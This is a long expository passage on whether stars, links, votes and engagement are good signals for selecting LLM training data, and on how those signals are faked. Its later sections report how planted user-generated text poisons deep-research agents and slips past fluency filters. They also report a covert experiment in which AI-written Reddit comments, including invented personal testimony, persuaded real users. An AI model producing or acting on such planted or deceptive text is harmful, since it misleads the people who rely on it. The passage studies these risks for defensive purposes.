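At least part of the gap between the model trained on starred code and the base model must come from which files the stars selected, rather than how little text they left. At roughly three characters a token, the starred files come to about 28 billion tokens, so the model went through them about four times, while the base model went through its text only about 1.3 times. That repetition could explain a gap late in training, but Ben Allal and colleagues point out that the model trained on starred code had already fallen behind early on. Neither model had repeated much text in the first quarter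 of the run, so a model trained on a random third of the files should have kept level with the base model during that period.

It is less clear what was wrong with those files. Both tests use short, self-contained functions like those students write as exercises, and repositories of such exercises rarely get stars. The code in a popular web framework may be excellent and still give a model little practice at such problems. Both measures also have limitations. Pass@100 counts a problem as solved if at least one of 100 attempts succeeds, so it favours a model that tries many different approaches. The line-filling test used functions written by an OpenAI model and counted a correct line as a failure if it differed from that model's version.

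*OpenCoder* (2024) reports the same outcome from a later experiment with two 1.5-billion-parameter models. The model trained on a full code collection did better than the one trained only on files with 5 or more stars. The *OpenCoder* team assumes that starred code is better on average but less varied. It also notes that filtering by stars can lower the training loss. A lower loss usually indicates a better model, but less varied code is also easier to predict. These results suggest that the rule about stars probably contributed little to the improvement Dolma's builders saw when they adopted StarCoder's filtering rules.

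Selecting code by its content has a better record. *CodeShell Technical Report* (2024) reports training two one-billion-parameter models on 2 billion tokens each, one on a random sample and the other on the code that a quality scorer ranked highest. The second model scored nearly twice as high. Because the sets were the same size, this comparison avoids the question of data volume that complicates the star experiments. However, 2 billion tokens is very little training data, and doubling a low score is easier than doubling a high one. *Seed-Coder* (2025) also describes filtering by content, using a model to rate each GitHub file for qualities such as clarity and modularity.

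Some developers still use stars to select material other than code. For *Step 3.5 Flash* (2026), the developers took bug reports, proposed changes and edit histories only from projects with more than 10 stars. They filtered the code itself by its content, using rules they had loosened to keep more variety. Although people can buy stars as well as votes, this division is sensible because a project that nobody uses has few discussions worth collecting.

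### Pages from well-linked websites

A link to a web page is a little like a vote for it. PageRank, the measure behind Google's original search engine, gives a page a high score if many other pages link to it, especially pages with high scores themselves. Li and colleagues, who built the DCLM testbed, thought well-linked pages might make better training text. They used Common Crawl's scores for whole hosts, so every article on a newspaper's site had the same score.

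They sorted cleaned web pages into fifths by this score, then trained a 1.4-billion-parameter model on each fifth and another on a sample of the whole pool. The table gives results on CORE, an average over 22 tasks, scaled so that guessing scores 0 and a perfect model scores 100.

| Pages used | CORE |
|---|---|
| Highest fifth by PageRank | 26.1 |
| Second fifth | 27.3 |
| Third fifth | 26.6 |
| Fourth fifth | 26.3 |
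| Lowest fifth | 27.1 |
| Whole pool | 27.8 |

The most popular hosts scored lowest, but choosing obscure hosts did not help either. The five fifths average 26.7, about a point below the pool, although together they contain the same pages. The pool may score higher because each fifth lacks kinds of site that the others have. A shortage of text is an unlikely explanation, since each run needed only 28.8 billion tokens and a fifth of the cleaned pool probably held over 40 billion.

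The evidence that variety helped is weak. If the six results differed only by luck, the pool would still come first one time in six, and Li and colleagues acknowledge that they could not sufficiently explore the variation between runs. The safer conclusion is only that host-level PageRank was no use as a filter, though a score for each page might work better.

### Upvoted answers as examples of good writing

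The same team did much better with a classifier trained partly on upvoted Reddit answers. In a comparison of filters at the same model size, a model trained on the pages this classifier chose had a CORE score of 30.2, compared with 28.6 when a language model judged whether each page was useful for training, 27.5 with no quality filter, and 26.1 with the top fifth of pages by PageRank.

Votes determined which Reddit answers the classifier learned from. For the ELI5 half of the good examples, the team used votes to compare answers to the same question, pairing each question with its top-scoring answer, or the longest of them if there was a tie. It kept a pair only if the question had a score of at least 0, the answer had a score of at least 5, and the thread had at least three comments.

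The team then tried other sets of good examples, this time with models of 6.9 billion parameters trained on 138 billion tokens. The table includes results for the MMLU exam, where guessing would give a score of about 25.

| Good examples given to the classifier | Pages kept | CORE | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| No classifier | All | 38.3 | 25.4 |
| OpenHermes 2.5 and ELI5 | Top 10% | 41.0 | 29.2 |
| OpenHermes 2.5 and ELI5 | Top 15% | 39.8 | 27.2 |
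| OpenHermes 2.5 and ELI5 | Top 20% | 38.7 | 24.2 |
| Wikipedia | Top 10% | 35.7 | 27.0 |
| OpenWebText2 | Top 10% | 34.7 | 25.0 |
| Wikipedia, OpenWebText2 and books | Top 10% | 37.5 | 24.4 |

All three classifiers trained on the more conventional examples scored lower on CORE than using no classifier. The lowest score came from the one trained on OpenWebText2, whose pages also came from upvoted Reddit links. Reddit votes helped choose both the best and the worst set of examples, so they can hardly explain the difference in scores. The format of the examples probably matters more, because ELI5 and OpenHermes 2.5 both consist of requests followed by responses, and many of the test questions have a similar form.

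Using votes to pick a classifier's training examples also has different effects from filtering by popularity. A filter based on stars or PageRank judges each file or page by its own popularity, so it removes excellent projects that nobody noticed. A classifier learns from about 100,000 answers, so the votes on any one of them, such as a joke with an undeserved 400 points, hardly matter. A page that nobody noticed can still score well. Averaging over many answers removes much of the luck in the voting, but it preserves whatever popular answers have in common, such as a chatty tone.

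Li and colleagues found that people's judgements of quality were of limited value for identifying good training text, which is discouraging for anyone who hopes to use votes.

Good filtering may also reduce the value of adding reputable sources. The team replaced a third of the training text with a mixture of Wikipedia, books, Stack Exchange, scientific papers and code. This raised the CORE score by 2.2 points when the rest of the text came from C4, an older and more loosely filtered web corpus, but lowered it by 1.2 points when the rest came from pages chosen by the classifier. The experiment doesn't show what Stack Exchange contributed by itself.

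### What a quality classifier selects

It would be natural to assume that the classifier works by finding web pages that resemble the good examples. *Removing Noise, not Finding Gold* (2025) argues that this is not why such filters help. To see how they could work differently, suppose a classifier trains on equal numbers of good examples and random web pages. Ideally, its score for a text *x* would be

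$$s(x)=\frac{p_G(x)}{p_G(x)+p_W(x)}$$

where *p<sub>G</sub>* is how common such text is among the good examples and *p<sub>W</sub>* is how common it is among the web pages.

Suppose personal anecdotes make up 10% of the good examples and 5% of the web, while explanations of physics make up 1% of the good examples and 0.1% of the web. The anecdotes score 0.67 and the physics scores 0.91, so a strict filter keeps the physics and drops the anecdotes, even though anecdotes are ten times as common among the good examples. The filter favours the kinds of good example that are rarest on the web, and works mainly by removing typical web pages.

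In some of the experiments in *Removing Noise, not Finding Gold*, when there were enough good examples to train on directly, a model trained on the filtered web text beat one trained on those examples. Filtering reliably improved test scores, but training on the selected text did not help a model learn lower-quality text faster, as it should have if the selected text were better in some general sense.

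A classifier trained to tell upvoted answers from ordinary pages learns nothing from qualities the two share. If most pages about astronomy are accurate, accuracy will do little to raise an astronomy page's score. *Is a Document Educational or Just Wikipedia-Style?* (2026) raises a similar problem with classifiers trained on a language model's ratings of educational value. As its title suggests, these classifiers may be responding to an encyclopedic style.

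### Popular tweets

The most alarming results come from Twitter (now X). In *LLMs Can Get "Brain Rot"*, Xing, Hong and colleagues (2025) gave four chat models continual pretraining (further next-token training) on tweets from 2021 to 2023. They measured a tweet's popularity by adding up its likes, retweets, replies and quotes.

The "junk" set contained tweets of under 30 tokens with a popularity above 500, which fewer than 3% of tweets reach. The control set contained tweets of over 100 tokens that had drawn no reaction. These came to only 1.22 million tokens, so the team cut the junk set to the same size. After training each model on the tweets, the team gave it a short round of instruction tuning, which trains it to follow requests.

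The team mixed the two sets in different proportions to see whether more junk did more harm. The table shows the results for Llama 3 8B Instruct, a chat model from Meta with 8 billion parameters. ARC-Challenge has school science questions, which the model answered after being asked to think step by step. RULER tests whether the model can find and combine information in a long text. For AdvBench, a higher number means the model was more willing to help with harmful requests. The last column shows ARC-Challenge results from a separate experiment, in which GPT-4o mini labelled tweets as junk by their content, such as clickbait or exaggerated claims.

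| Share of junk | ARC-Challenge | RULER | AdvBench risk | ARC-Challenge, junk chosen by content |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 77.2 | 93.9 | 61.4 | 77.2 |
| 0% | 72.1 | 89.7 | 68.0 | 76.6 |
| 20% | 71.2 | 89.7 | 68.6 | 77.6 |
| 50% | 69.3 | 80.0 | 89.0 | 77.3 |
| 80% | 64.1 | 79.0 | 90.6 | 77.6 |
| 100% | 57.2 | 71.0 | 88.8 | 67.7 |

Reasoning and use of long texts got worse as the share of short, popular tweets in the training data rose. When GPT-4o mini chose the junk tweets instead, the ARC-Challenge score barely changed until the training data contained no good tweets.

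The posts in the main junk set were both short and popular, so the team also tested each property separately. It also trained models on random tweets and on C4. The next table combines these results, again for Llama 3 8B Instruct.

| Text used for further training | ARC-Challenge | RULER |
|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 77.2 | 93.9 |
| Long tweets, any popularity | 75.2 | 90.1 |
| Long, unpopular tweets | 72.1 | 89.7 |
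| Unpopular tweets, any length | 70.7 | 83.9 |
| Random tweets | 66.8 | 76.4 |
| C4 web text | 66.6 | 90.3 |
| Short tweets, any popularity | 65.2 | 73.2 |
| Short, popular tweets | 57.2 | 71.0 |
| Popular tweets, any length | 54.1 | 70.2 |

Models trained on unpopular tweets scored 70.7 on ARC-Challenge, while those trained on popular tweets scored 54.1. Popularity by itself made a difference of 16.6 points, compared with 10 points for length. Length made the bigger difference on RULER, which makes sense because RULER tests the reading of long texts.

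The comparison with random tweets matters most to a corpus builder, because nobody proposes training only on unpopular tweets. In this experiment, selecting tweets by engagement was worse than not selecting. The model trained on popular tweets of any length scored 12.7 points lower on ARC-Challenge and 6.2 points lower on RULER than the model trained on random tweets.

Xing and colleagues can't say exactly why training on short, popular tweets made models worse. They note that a poor tweet can become popular because an influential account posted it. The short, popular tweets were also angrier and more negative than the long, unpopular ones, and their writers referred to themselves more often. Repetition doesn't explain the result, because the long, unpopular tweets contained more duplicates (14.1% against 5.1%).

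Much of the damage was unrelated to popularity, though. Training on C4 lowered the ARC-Challenge score by 10.6 points, about half of the 20-point drop from short, popular tweets. Further training on almost any raw text seems to make a finished chat model worse. With a learning rate ten times smaller, which makes each training step change the model less, the difference between the junk and control scores on RULER shrank from 18.7 points to 4.3.

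The headline figures also come from the most sensitive of the four models. On ARC-Challenge, the difference between junk and control was 14.9 points for Llama 3 8B Instruct but only 3.9 to 6.7 points for the three Qwen models from Alibaba, which had 0.5 billion to 7 billion parameters. The team also tried a Llama model with 70 billion parameters, whose score on ARC-Challenge without step-by-step reasoning fell from 57.8 to 52.7. That result has no control for comparison, so some of the fall may come from further training of any kind.

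The results on personality are weaker still. After training on the junk tweets, Llama's score for psychopathy on a questionnaire-style test rose from 2.2 to 75.7. But it also rose to 39.7 after training on the control tweets, and the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model's score stayed close to zero in both cases.

The main effect of training on short, popular tweets may have been a habit of skipping reasoning. After this training, 75% of the model's wrong answers on ARC-Challenge contained no reasoning, compared with 30% after training on short tweets of any popularity. The habit was hard to remove, and the model still scored 17.3 points below the original on ARC-Challenge after ten times as much instruction tuning. Feedback from GPT-4o mini on each answer eventually reduced the skipped reasoning to about the original level, so the model had probably kept some of its ability to reason.

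These results don't show what popular tweets would do in ordinary pretraining. Llama 3 8B had already trained on about 15 trillion tokens, about 12 million times as many as the junk set contained. The tweets had such a large effect because they came last and on their own, whereas in pretraining they would be mixed with other text. Xing and colleagues say they meant to study updates to existing models, and they warn against applying the results to sites such as Reddit, where posts are often longer and belong to a discussion. The study is good evidence against updating a chat model with viral tweets, but only weak evidence about weighting forum posts by score.

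### Votes as comparisons

Votes have done better when developers used them to teach a model which of two texts people prefer. This kind of model, called a preference model, gives each text a score, which should be higher for text that people like better. Developers use preference models to train chatbots, but collecting the human comparisons they learn from is expensive. In *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment* (2021), Askell, Bai and colleagues at Anthropic tried training preference models first on free comparisons from public websites.

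For Stack Exchange, they gave each answer the score

$$\text{score}=\operatorname{round}\!\big(\log_2(1+\text{upvotes})\big)+\begin{cases}1 & \text{if the asker accepted it}\\ 0 & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

and gave −1 to any answer whose vote total was negative. They then picked two answers to the same question with different scores and treated the higher one as better. Because of the rounding, answers with 5 to 10 points count as equal unless the asker accepted one of them, so the model never has to learn from such a small difference.

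The three answers about the slow drain, with 30, 9 and 3 points, would get scores of 5, 3 and 2, so the model would learn to rate baking soda and vinegar above cleaning the trap. The logarithm narrows the gaps between the answers, but each pair records only which answer scored higher.

This produced 5.8 million training pairs. Reddit supplied another 1.1 million, each containing the same discussion with two different final comments. The team used only subreddits it considered high quality, such as ELI5 and r/AskHistorians. A further 1.4 million pairs came from Wikipedia edits that reversed suspected vandalism, with the restored version counted as better.

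Models trained first on these pairs needed fewer expensive human comparisons afterwards. The team tested them on judging summaries, choosing sensible endings to short descriptions, and five sets of ethical questions. With only 500 pairs from the task being tested, the first stage clearly helped only models with more than about a billion parameters. With 5,000 pairs, the benefit was smaller. The first stage helped even though programming answers have little in common with tasks such as judging ethical dilemmas.

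Surprisingly, the model did better when its training left out part of the ranking. Suppose answer A beat answer B. In the ranked version, the model learned to give A a higher score than B. In the binary version, the team put the word "good" or "bad" in front of each answer, and the model learned to prefer A marked "good" to A marked "bad", and B marked "bad" to B marked "good". It never compared A with B directly. On average, the binary version was 5 percentage points more accurate after training on 500 pairs from the final task and 2 points more accurate after 5,000.

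Askell and colleagues suspect that a model trained on rankings learns a rigid order based on Stack Exchange's tastes, which it has to unlearn when the next task requires a different order. A model that has learned only to tell good from bad would have less to unlearn. An experiment with artificial data seemed to support this explanation. The explanation also fits the finding that votes mean different things in different communities, because a good-or-bad label carries over less of one site's taste than an exact ranking does.

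Another of their experiments is more directly relevant to training weights. The extra stage combined two goals, learning which text was better and learning to predict the better text word by word. Only this combination helped consistently. Training only on the second goal, which amounts to further pretraining on the winning posts, was about as good as skipping the stage. Training only on the first helped when there was little data for the final task, but with more data it did worse than skipping the stage. The team thinks that a model trained only on comparisons picks up trivial clues such as length.

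In this case, the useful information came from comparing the more popular text with the less popular text. A corpus filter removes the less popular text, so a model can't learn what made the difference. However, the tests measured how well a model judges text, not how much it knows, so they don't show that weighting a corpus by votes would fail.

The votes may not explain all of the improvement from training on comparisons, either. The team also tried replacing every losing Reddit comment with one written by a language model. Models trained on those pairs did better at choosing endings and somewhat better at judging summaries, perhaps because both tests contain text written by models. On the ethical questions, which contain no such text, the results were mixed.

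### When there is compute to spare

If filtering by popularity reduces variety, it should do more harm when a developer has enough compute to train on everything. Mohri and colleagues found roughly this for filters in general. Their larger models eventually did best when trained on the unfiltered sample of the web, and this happened sooner as the models grew. But the smallest model, with 15 million parameters, showed no sign of ever doing better with the unfiltered sample than with four of the five filtered versions.

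The sizes of the filtered sets help to explain why the DCLM classifier did poorly in long runs. The loosest filter, which required a few common English words, kept 50.4% of the 670-million-token sample. The full DCLM recipe, including its classifier, kept 2.1%, or about 14 million tokens. A run of 10 billion tokens would repeat that set about 700 times, but the full sample only 15 times. The researchers scaled everything down in proportion, so the comparison is internally fair, but no developer repeats text 700 times. The poor result is therefore compatible with the classifier's success at DCLM's scale, where there was plenty of fresh text.

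Mohri and colleagues mainly measured how well a model predicted text from three reference collections, while Li's team used exam-style tests. According to Mohri and colleagues, *Removing Noise, not Finding Gold* found that filtering with a quality classifier may improve a model's test scores without making it better at predicting high-quality text.

Forum text runs out much sooner than the web as a whole. Dolma's Reddit portion came to less than 90 billion tokens after filtering, so a developer training on several trillion tokens could include all of it and have room for the posts that the vote threshold removed. Those posts would displace other text and would need to be better than what they replaced. But a threshold chosen when compute is limited may discard posts that a larger run could use. In a larger run, the developer could give low-scoring posts a small weight instead of none.

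## Paid posts, bought votes and content written for engagement

The developers who filtered code by GitHub stars assumed the counts were genuine, but people can buy stars, as well as votes on other sites. Money can also distort reputation metadata even when every vote is honest. A company may pay someone to write posts that look like ordinary opinions, and a platform may pay its users for the reactions their posts attract.

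When posts are weighted by votes, bought votes raise the weight of any post they go to. A paid post gains weight only if readers upvote it or whoever paid for it also buys votes. A post written for engagement usually gains weight, because its author was seeking much the same reaction that votes measure.

### Fake stars on GitHub

GitHub stars are worth buying because programmers act on them. Borges and Valente (2018), in *What's in a GitHub Star?*, surveyed 791 developers who had recently starred a project, and about 73% said they considered the number of stars before using or contributing to a project. People who give stars may care more about them than other programmers do. About half used stars as bookmarks, so even a genuine star may only mean that someone intended to come back to the project.

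He, Kapravelos and colleagues (2024), in *Six Million (Suspected) Fake Stars on GitHub*, searched GitHub's public records from July 2019 to December 2024 for stars that sellers had probably supplied. Some suspicious accounts had starred a single project, done almost nothing else, and never returned. Others repeatedly starred the same projects at about the same time. Sellers have a limited number of accounts and promise quick delivery, so they use the same accounts together for one customer after another. The team searched for groups of at least 50 accounts and 10 projects in which at least 25 of the accounts had starred each project within 30 days. They found 4.93 million stars this way and another 1.06 million from the accounts that never returned.

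A project with fake stars may not have bought them, because sellers' accounts also star famous projects, apparently to look normal. The team therefore kept only projects that had a month with more than 50 new fake stars, where these made up more than half of that month's new stars. Fake stars also had to make up more than 10% of the project's total stars. This left 18,617 projects and about 301,000 accounts.

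Nobody outside GitHub can check whether a particular star is fake, so He and colleagues tested the method indirectly. It flagged 81% of the projects in a malware campaign that other researchers had already exposed. By January 2025, 90% of all flagged projects had disappeared from GitHub, compared with 5% of a random sample of projects with at least 50 stars. GitHub may have removed many of them for malware rather than fake stars, but the difference shows that the flagged projects were unusual.

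The six million fake stars were less than 2% of the 326 million stars in the records, but most were recent and they were concentrated in a few projects. Fake-star campaigns became more common from 2022 and surged in 2024. In July 2024, one in six of the projects that gained at least 50 stars had run a campaign. Most of the deleted projects had names that promised pirated software, game cheats or cryptocurrency bots, and He and colleagues infer that they were mainly meant to spread malware. Many of the surviving projects were more respectable, including AI start-ups' products, code for academic papers and programming tutorials.

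A filter that requires five stars doesn't protect against any of this, since sellers usually deliver at least 50 at a time. Probably little bad code got into training sets this way, though, because 84% of the flagged projects were active for less than ten days, so many would have gone before anyone copied them. But the study ignored projects with fewer than 50 suspected fake stars, so it would have missed any that passed a threshold of five with stars from a few friends.

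Bought stars were followed by few additional real ones. When a project's fake stars rose by 1%, its real stars rose by about 0.07% the next month and 0.03% the month after, and then the association turned slightly negative. The association for real stars was about five times as large. He et al. warn that these findings don't establish cause, because an inexperienced owner may both buy stars and lose users. In an experiment by Muchnik, Aral and Taylor, by contrast, one false upvote raised a comment's final rating by 25% on average. The results may differ because adopting software takes more effort than upvoting a comment, so people look at more than the count.

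### Bought votes on Reddit

GitHub's records show which account gave each star and when. Reddit publishes only the total, so a bought vote is visible only as a higher score, and outsiders can't search for accounts that vote together.

Reddit revokes close to two million inauthentic votes a day, according to Engadget's *Reddit to combat AI with more AI*. PPC Land's *Reddit at 21* adds that these votes are removed from the public tally. The figure counts only the votes Reddit caught and doesn't show how long they stood. If a false vote lifts a post for an hour and real readers upvote it in that time, their votes presumably stay after Reddit removes the false one.

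A corpus builder benefits from this clean-up only if they copy the scores after it happens. An archive that records each post within minutes will include some votes that Reddit later revokes. Recording posts a month later gives better scores but misses any that people have deleted in the meantime.

### Posts with a client behind them

Brands have long planted praise on forums, and they now also do it so that chatbots such as ChatGPT and Gemini, which draw on Reddit, will recommend them. Pixel Envy's *Marketers Are Hoping Brand Mentions on Reddit Will Influence Chatbots* quotes a report in The Verge on the start-ups, brands and agencies that have come to Reddit for this purpose. Marketers call the practice generative engine optimisation, after search engine optimisation, the older practice of getting pages to the top of search results.

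A client pays for a post, often through an agency, and it appears under an ordinary username. *Companies Are Using Reddit to Manipulate ChatGPT and Google AI Search* (Koebler, 2026) describes how this affected r/biohackers, a forum about supplements and experimental drugs. Its moderators said that companies selling peptides and hormone treatments had been planting posts for chatbots to pick up. The moderators banned all new posts on both subjects, including those from people with honest questions.

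Reddit said in July 2026 that its automated systems had caught about 25,000 spammy posts and comments a day in the first quarter of the year, according to The Star's *Reddit is cracking down on AI marketing slop with its own AI* (2026). The figure covers all kinds of spam, and the company attributed a rise in detections mostly to better tools.

Estimating how much Reddit misses is much harder. Vijeh, in *Does Reddit have an astroturfing problem?*, looked for signs of paid praise in 51,129 comments from six subreddits about knives. In threads where people asked what to buy, the 5% of accounts that mentioned brands most heavily wrote 11.3% of all brand mentions, compared with 7.9% expected by chance. For one brand they wrote 31%. That looks suspicious, but the accounts were similar to a comparison group in age (four and a half years) and in the number of subreddits where they were active (66).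 They could be paid promoters with well-kept accounts or people who like one make of knife. Vijeh concludes that the data show concentration but not who paid for it.

Whether votes raise or lower the weight of a paid post depends on how good the post is. Readers ignore or downvote a clumsy advertisement. But suppose a tap manufacturer had paid for the plumber's reply about limescale, with its correct diagnosis, and added only a sentence recommending its own brand of cartridge. Readers would be right to upvote the reply. Because votes apply to the whole post, a corpus builder who weighted it by votes would give extra weight to the advertisement as well as the diagnosis.

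### Live search and training

Marketers who place posts on Reddit are mostly trying to influence chatbots' live web searches. The chatbot reads pages while it composes an answer, so a new post can affect the answer almost immediately. The head of one agency told Bloomberg, in a report The Star also carried, that ChatGPT had cited some of the agency's posts within a day.

A single user-written page can mislead an AI system that retrieves it. Google's AI Overviews once recommended adding glue to pizza sauce after retrieving an 11-year-old joke from Reddit. *Deep-Research Agents Can Be Poisoned via User-Generated Content* (Zhang, Triedman and Shmatikov, 2026) studies AI agents that run many searches and write a report on what they find. Sites such as Reddit, Wikipedia and YouTube supplied 17–23% of the pages that three open systems retrieved, and the same few pages kept turning up for related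 questions. The researchers simulated the effect of someone adding misleading text to such a page, without posting anything online. In one test with 460 questions about supplements, 10% of the reports recommended a compound that does not exist.

This kind of influence can also fall quickly. Axios' *Reddit fades from ChatGPT citations* (2026) reports measurements by Promptwatch, which tracks what chatbots cite. Reddit supplied 3.83% of ChatGPT's search citations from mid-July to early August 2026, and 0.52% a week or so later. Promptwatch warned that a fault in its data collection could explain the drop. *The August Citation Shift* (2026), by Brandlight, another company that tracks citations, reports an 88.9% fall in one week, which makes a fault less likely. Promptwatch found much smaller falls in Google's AI products, so the cause was probably a change at OpenAI rather than on Reddit.

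Influence through training is slower and harder to buy. The post has to stay online until someone copies it, get through the corpus builder's filters, and compete with everything else in the corpus on the same subject. Months later, the marketer has no good way to tell whether it made any difference. But if it did, the effect lasts as long as the model is in use, and neither deleting the post nor changing how the chatbot searches will undo it.

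These measurements don't concern training, and they give no reason to think that marketers have influenced a model through its training data. But posts written for search engines stay on the forum, where corpus builders collect them with everything else. *Buying Reddit To Win AI Citations Is The New Link Farm* (Manic, 2026) compares planting Reddit posts to buying links from worthless websites, which worked on Google until its 2012 Penguin update began to penalise it, and predicts that planted posts will stop working too. If search engines do quickly stop promoting these posts, that won't remove their influence from models already trained on them.

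The usual text filters may not catch planted text. Zhang and colleagues compared 300 passages containing planted text with 300 ordinary ones, using three measures of how predictable the wording was. The passages with planted text were slightly more predictable, because a language model had written the additions in smoother prose than real users write. A filter that dropped unpredictable text would therefore tend to keep the planted passages and remove genuine ones, and selecting for fluent text risks the same error.

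### AI-written accounts with real karma

Between November 2024 and March 2025, researchers at the University of Zurich used accounts to post AI-written comments on r/changemyview without telling the subreddit's members or moderators. People there post an opinion, invite others to argue against it, and award a "delta" to replies that change their mind. The researchers' summary, *Can AI Change Your View?* (2025), describes a program that wrote 16 candidate replies to each post and had a language model choose the best. One of the researchers checked the comments before they were posted.

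The accounts gathered more than 10,000 points of comment karma. The Decoder's *Researchers used AI to manipulate Reddit users, scrapped study after backlash* reports 1,783 comments, so the comments averaged between five and six points each, well above Dolma's threshold of 3. A few popular comments may account for much of the total. As far as anyone knows, all the votes came from real people who liked what they read.

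The comments also persuaded people. Replies by models given only the post won deltas 17% of the time, and replies by models also given a guess at the poster's age, sex and politics won them 18% of the time. Human replies won them 3% of the time, though that figure includes every comment, however hasty. The researchers counted only 478 of the 1,061 posts, because they left out those that were later deleted.

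The team also tested replies from a version of GPT-4o that it had trained on past comments with deltas. These replies won deltas 9% of the time, about half as often as replies from models without this training. This is a small and indirect test of training on text that readers rewarded. The other replies came from a mixture of three models, so the training may not explain the whole difference, and GPT-4o may have learned mainly the subreddit's style from the winning comments.

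Accounts in an experiment on Reddit persuaded people with AI-generated posts that told false personal stories. According to Retraction Watch's *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns* (2025), the accounts posed as a rape victim, a trauma counsellor and a Black man opposed to Black Lives Matter, among others. Readers could not check these stories, so their votes could not reflect whether the stories were true. A model trained on the comments would learn from invented personal testimony.

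The researchers report that no member ever voiced a suspicion that AI had written the comments, but members may have kept quiet because the subreddit's rules discourage them from accusing one another of using AI. Nothing in the public record distinguished the accounts until the experiment was revealed. The researchers then apologised for breaking the subreddit's rules, and Reddit banned the accounts. 404 Media's *Reddit issuing formal legal demands against researchers who conducted secret AI experiment* reports that the company also threatened legal action and that the team decided not to publish its results. An archive from March 2025 would contain the comments and their karma, but no sign of the experiment or the bans.

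### Payment by the platform

Platforms themselves now pay for popular posts. X began sharing advertising revenue with some of its users in 2023, and in late 2024 it switched to payments based on how much its paying subscribers engage with a post. Meta pays people on Facebook according to how well their videos, photos and text posts perform. When Reddit's scheme began in 2023, it paid members for awards that readers bought, at a higher rate for members with more karma. The rules change often, but under all of these schemes a popular post can earn its author money without an outside client.

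Content written for engagement shows up most plainly in the metadata because it is meant to get high counts. The author's account is real, and the reactions usually are too. The effect of weighting depends on which reactions are counted. A post that makes people furious may draw thousands of replies, and each angry reply would raise its weight in a sum of likes, retweets, replies and quotes, like the one in Xing and colleagues' study of models trained on popular tweets. A Reddit score would at least partly reflect readers' anger, because they can downvote. A dataset builder with only engagement counts would do better to use likes alone, or likes as a share of all reactions, than the sum of all reactions.

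The tweets that harmed models in that study dated from 2021 to 2023, mostly before X paid for engagement, so payment can't be the main reason that popular tweets made poor training text. Payment may have made them worse since then, but that would be difficult to measure because X also changed how it ranks and moderates posts during the same period.

### How training weights raise the price of a vote

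One study opens with a remark by the social scientist Donald Campbell that the more people rely on an indicator for decisions, the more pressure there will be to corrupt it. If votes were also used to weight a pretraining corpus, one more decision would depend on them.

How many votes a manipulator would buy depends on the formula. Suppose each extra unit of weight in a training corpus is worth *B* to the manipulator and each vote costs *c*. If a post's weight is the natural logarithm of 1 + *S*, where *S* is its score, the next vote adds about 1/(1 + *S*) to the weight. It pays to keep buying until

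$$\frac{B}{1+S}=c,\qquad\text{so}\qquad S=\frac{B}{c}-1$$

If *B* is $5 and a vote costs 10 cents, the manipulator stops buying at 49 points. If a large developer then starts weighting by votes and *B* doubles, the manipulator stops at 99. If the weight is simply the score, each vote is worth the same, so a manipulator who gains from the first vote will keep buying until the site intervenes. With Dolma's threshold of 3, nobody has a reason to buy more than two votes for a comment, since it starts with its author's own point. The rules that make the most use of differences in score therefore also give manipulators the most reason to buy votes.

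At present *B* is probably close to zero. Marketers who don't know whether any developer uses votes have little reason to buy them to influence training. That would change if a leading developer announced that it used them. Keeping such rules secret gives closed developers some protection, which open projects lose by publishing their thresholds.

AI-written posts could also create a feedback loop, even if no one intends harm. A developer trains a model on upvoted comments, people use the model to write more comments in the same style, and readers upvote those too. The next training corpus then includes these comments with high scores.

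### Votes from before the incentive

One defence is to use only votes that people cast before anyone had much reason to fake them. This works best for GitHub, where every star has a date. Star-buying campaigns became common only after 2022, so a builder could avoid most bought stars by counting only those given up to the end of 2021. For Reddit, the builder needs an old copy of the scores, such as an archive from 2018, because filtering by post date may still let in recent votes on old threads.

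No period was entirely free of bought votes. Earlier research cited by He and colleagues identified nearly 64,000 accounts suspected of taking part in the trade in GitHub stars between 2015 and 2019. Old votes also give no information about new posts, and they favour advice that has since gone out of date. A builder could instead train a text classifier on the old votes and apply it to newer posts. Marketers can't add to the old votes, but they can still learn to imitate the posts that received them.

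### Discounting votes that move together

If 20 votes come from one buyer, they should count as roughly one vote. Statisticians have a standard formula for this. If the votes of any two members of a group have a correlation of *ρ*, then *n* votes carry about as much information as

$$n_{\text{eff}}=\frac{n}{1+(n-1)\rho}$$

independent ones. In the example of the drain cleaner, 20 bought upvotes raised answer C's Wilson bound from 0.44 to 0.86, the highest of the three. If the builder knew that the 20 accounts always voted together (*ρ* = 1), they would count as one vote and the bound would be only 0.51. Even at a correlation of 0.2 they would count as about four, which gives a bound of 0.65, just below answer A's 0.67. At 0.1 they would count as about seven, and C would come first again.

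The defence works only if the correlation between the fake accounts' votes is visible, and a seller with enough accounts can hide it better by spreading them across customers. The defence can also penalise honest people. The 40 regulars of a small subreddit about antique clocks may read every post and upvote most of the same ones, and a program that uses only voting records could mistake them for a ring of fake accounts. As He and colleagues stress, their evidence is not enough to justify punishing anyone, because it will include some false alarms. A corpus builder can tolerate more mistakes than a platform, since a post that loses some weight in training is still on the forum.

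### Trust that spreads from known accounts

Instead of looking for bad voters, a builder could start from good ones. EigenTrust, an algorithm that Sepandar Kamvar, Mario Schlosser and Hector Garcia-Molina published in 2003 for file-sharing networks, can be adapted to votes. The builder chooses some accounts that are known to be genuine. Each account then passes trust to the authors it upvotes, in proportion to how often it upvotes them. The trust of account *j* is

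$$t_j=(1-a)\sum_i c_{ij}\,t_i+a\,p_j$$

where *c<sub>ij</sub>* is the share of account *i*'s upvotes that go to *j*, and *p<sub>j</sub>* divides a fixed amount of trust among the known accounts and gives everyone else none. The constant *a* sets how much trust returns to the known accounts at each step. A computer repeats the calculation until the numbers settle, and each vote then counts in proportion to the voter's trust.

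Ten thousand fake accounts that upvote only one another get no trust, because none flows in from outside. That is a great improvement on counting votes, where every new account helps. But any trust that does get in tends to stay and circulate. If a share *ℓ* of the outside accounts' upvotes, counted by trust, goes to the ring, then the ring ends up with this share of all trust:

$$T=\frac{(1-a)\,\ell}{a+(1-a)\,\ell}$$

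With *a* at 0.15 and *ℓ* at 2%, the ring holds about 10% of all trust, five times what outsiders gave it. Raising *a* to 0.5 cuts the ring's share to about 2%, but it also keeps trust close to the known accounts, so honest members whom those accounts rarely upvote would count for very little.

A ring can earn outside votes by writing posts people like, as the Zurich accounts did. EigenTrust would have given those accounts trust because real members upvoted them. Although it defends well against bought votes, it offers little protection against good writing by someone with a hidden purpose.

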